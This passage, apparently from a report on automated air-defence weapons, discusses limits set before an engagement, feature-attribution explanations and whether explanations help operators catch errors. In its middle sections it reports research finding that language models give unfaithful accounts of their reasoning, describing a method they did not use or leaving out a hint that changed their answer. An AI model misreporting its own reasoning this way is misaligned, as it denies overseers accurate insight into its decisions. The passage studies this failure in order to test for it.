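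Each added decision also takes time and creates another opportunity for error, as the launcher standby did in 2003. Crews need training to use a new button, so adding one is unlikely to compensate for a shorter course.

### Limits set before the engagement

When an engagement leaves no time for decisions, people can still decide beforehand where, when and against what the weapon may fire. The directive requires weapons to stay within limits of time and geography consistent with their commanders' intentions. A ship's crew can block sectors of fire, set a speed range or take the gun out of automatic mode while aircraft return.

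A crew can estimate the risk these limits create. Suppose a ship takes its gun out of automatic mode for 20 minutes around each of four helicopter landings a day. That is 80 of the day's 1,440 minutes, or 5.6%. If an attack is equally likely at any minute, there is a 5.6% chance that it comes during one of these periods.

An enemy who watches the landings can choose the worst moment to attack, so the real risk may be higher. The ship's officers can vary the landing times, ask another ship to cover theirs, or send the helicopter around a narrower blocked sector. They can discuss these options calmly in advance, using the designer's warnings and the testers' results.

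Limits work only while the assumptions behind them hold. A helicopter may return early with engine trouble, or a fighter may miss its planned route. On *Gettysburg*, members of the watch did not understand when and how the carrier's aircraft would return. If the people who set a limit lack that information, the weapon will follow the limit exactly and still fire at the wrong aircraft. Once a close-in engagement has begun, there is usually no time to correct the limit.

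### How software explains an AI's label

For systems that use machine learning, another possible remedy is to display a reason with each recommendation. One common method estimates how much each input contributed to the result. Tools such as LIME and SHAP do this by changing the inputs and measuring how the output changes. The estimate depends partly on what the software uses as a comparison.

The invented classifier described earlier scores a track as 0.04 × (speed − 250) + 0.5 × (angle − 5) and labels it a missile if the score is above zero. A jet flying at 260 metres per second and descending at 6 degrees scores 0.9. The table explains this score by comparing the jet with two different flights.

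| Comparison flight | Its score | Added by the jet's speed | Added by the jet's angle | The jet's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 250 m/s at 5° | 0 | +0.4 | +0.5 | +0.9 |
| 220 m/s at 5° | −1.2 | +1.6 | +0.5 | +0.9 |

The main reason for the label is the angle when the software compares against the faster flight, and the speed when it compares against the slower one. Both calculations are correct, but an operator who sees only "main reason: speed" does not know which comparison the software made.

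Another method is to find the smallest change that would produce a different label. The system would label this jet an "aircraft" if the jet slowed to just under 237.5 metres per second at the same angle, or if its descent became shallower than 4.2 degrees at the same speed. This explanation is often more useful to an operator because it shows how close the decision was and what to watch for next.

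Real networks are harder to explain because their inputs affect one another. Twenty inputs can be included or left out in about a million combinations (2^20), so the software usually tests a sample and estimates the rest. The estimate may be poor for unusual tracks, where the operator needs it most.

Some explanations of a neural network's output barely depend on what the network has learned. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) tested methods that highlight the parts of an image that supposedly led to a label. Several methods still produced very similar highlights after the network's weights were replaced with random numbers, which destroyed what it had learned. A soldier could therefore see a sensible outline around a tank and learn nothing about why the software called it a tank.

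### Plausible reasons that are not the real ones

A language model can write an explanation in ordinary sentences, which are easier to read than a list of numbers. But the process that writes the explanation may differ from the process that produced the answer. Researchers call an explanation faithful if it reflects the cause of the answer.

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, traced how an Anthropic model added 36 and 59. One part of the network estimated the size of the answer while another worked out its last digit. When they asked the model how it had reached the correct answer, 95, it described the method taught at school, adding the ones and carrying the 1. This explanation was plausible but did not describe what the network had done.

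Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) measured a similar problem in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. They gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint about the answer. When the models switched to the hinted answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its written reasoning 25% of the time on average, and DeepSeek R1 mentioned it 39% of the time.

Newer models have replaced both of these, so the percentages should not be applied to current ones. The tests also involved language models answering exam questions, not networks labelling radar tracks. They still show that a fluent explanation of a decision can leave out something that changed it. An air defence service would have to test its own system, and test it again after each update.

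Testers can do this by changing the supposed cause. Suppose software attached to the simple classifier gives the jet's speed as the reason it was labelled a missile. Slowing the jet from 260 to 240 metres per second leaves the label unchanged, because the score is still 0.1, but flattening the descent from 6 degrees to 4 changes the label. An operator who relied on the explanation would check the speed, find that it was high, and become more confident in a label that depended just as much on the angle.

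### Whether explanations help people catch mistakes

Even a faithful explanation may not help people who cannot tell a good reason from a bad one. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2025), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, asked people to judge how likely a language model's answers were to be correct. People overestimated the accuracy of answers that came with the model's usual explanations. Longer explanations made them more confident even when the answers were no more accurate.

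People made better judgements when the researchers changed the wording of the explanations to reflect the model's internal confidence. Designers could make an air defence display do the same, but this would help only if the model tends to be less confident when it is wrong, which may not be the case in unfamiliar conditions.

The military experiments are consistent with this. More detail made Israeli personnel as willing to accept a recommendation from a machine as from a human, but explanations did not improve people's performance on the simplified ship's radar.

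The earlier example of 108 disagreements shows roughly how good an explanation must be. The machine was right in 99 of them and wrong in 9. Suppose its explanation sounds weak in 10% of the cases where the machine is right and 15% of those where it is wrong. An operator who overrides the machine whenever the explanation sounds weak will correct about 1 error and create about 10.

Designers should therefore judge an explanation by whether it helps crews reject wrong labels without rejecting more of the right ones, not by how satisfying crews find it. A reason that the operator can check against another source is most likely to help in this way.

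Explanations also take time to read. At 240 words a minute, an operator needs 10 seconds to read a 40-word explanation, and longer to check it. That may be worthwhile for a Patriot crew with a minute to decide, but a close-in gun would fire 4 seconds before the operator finished reading.
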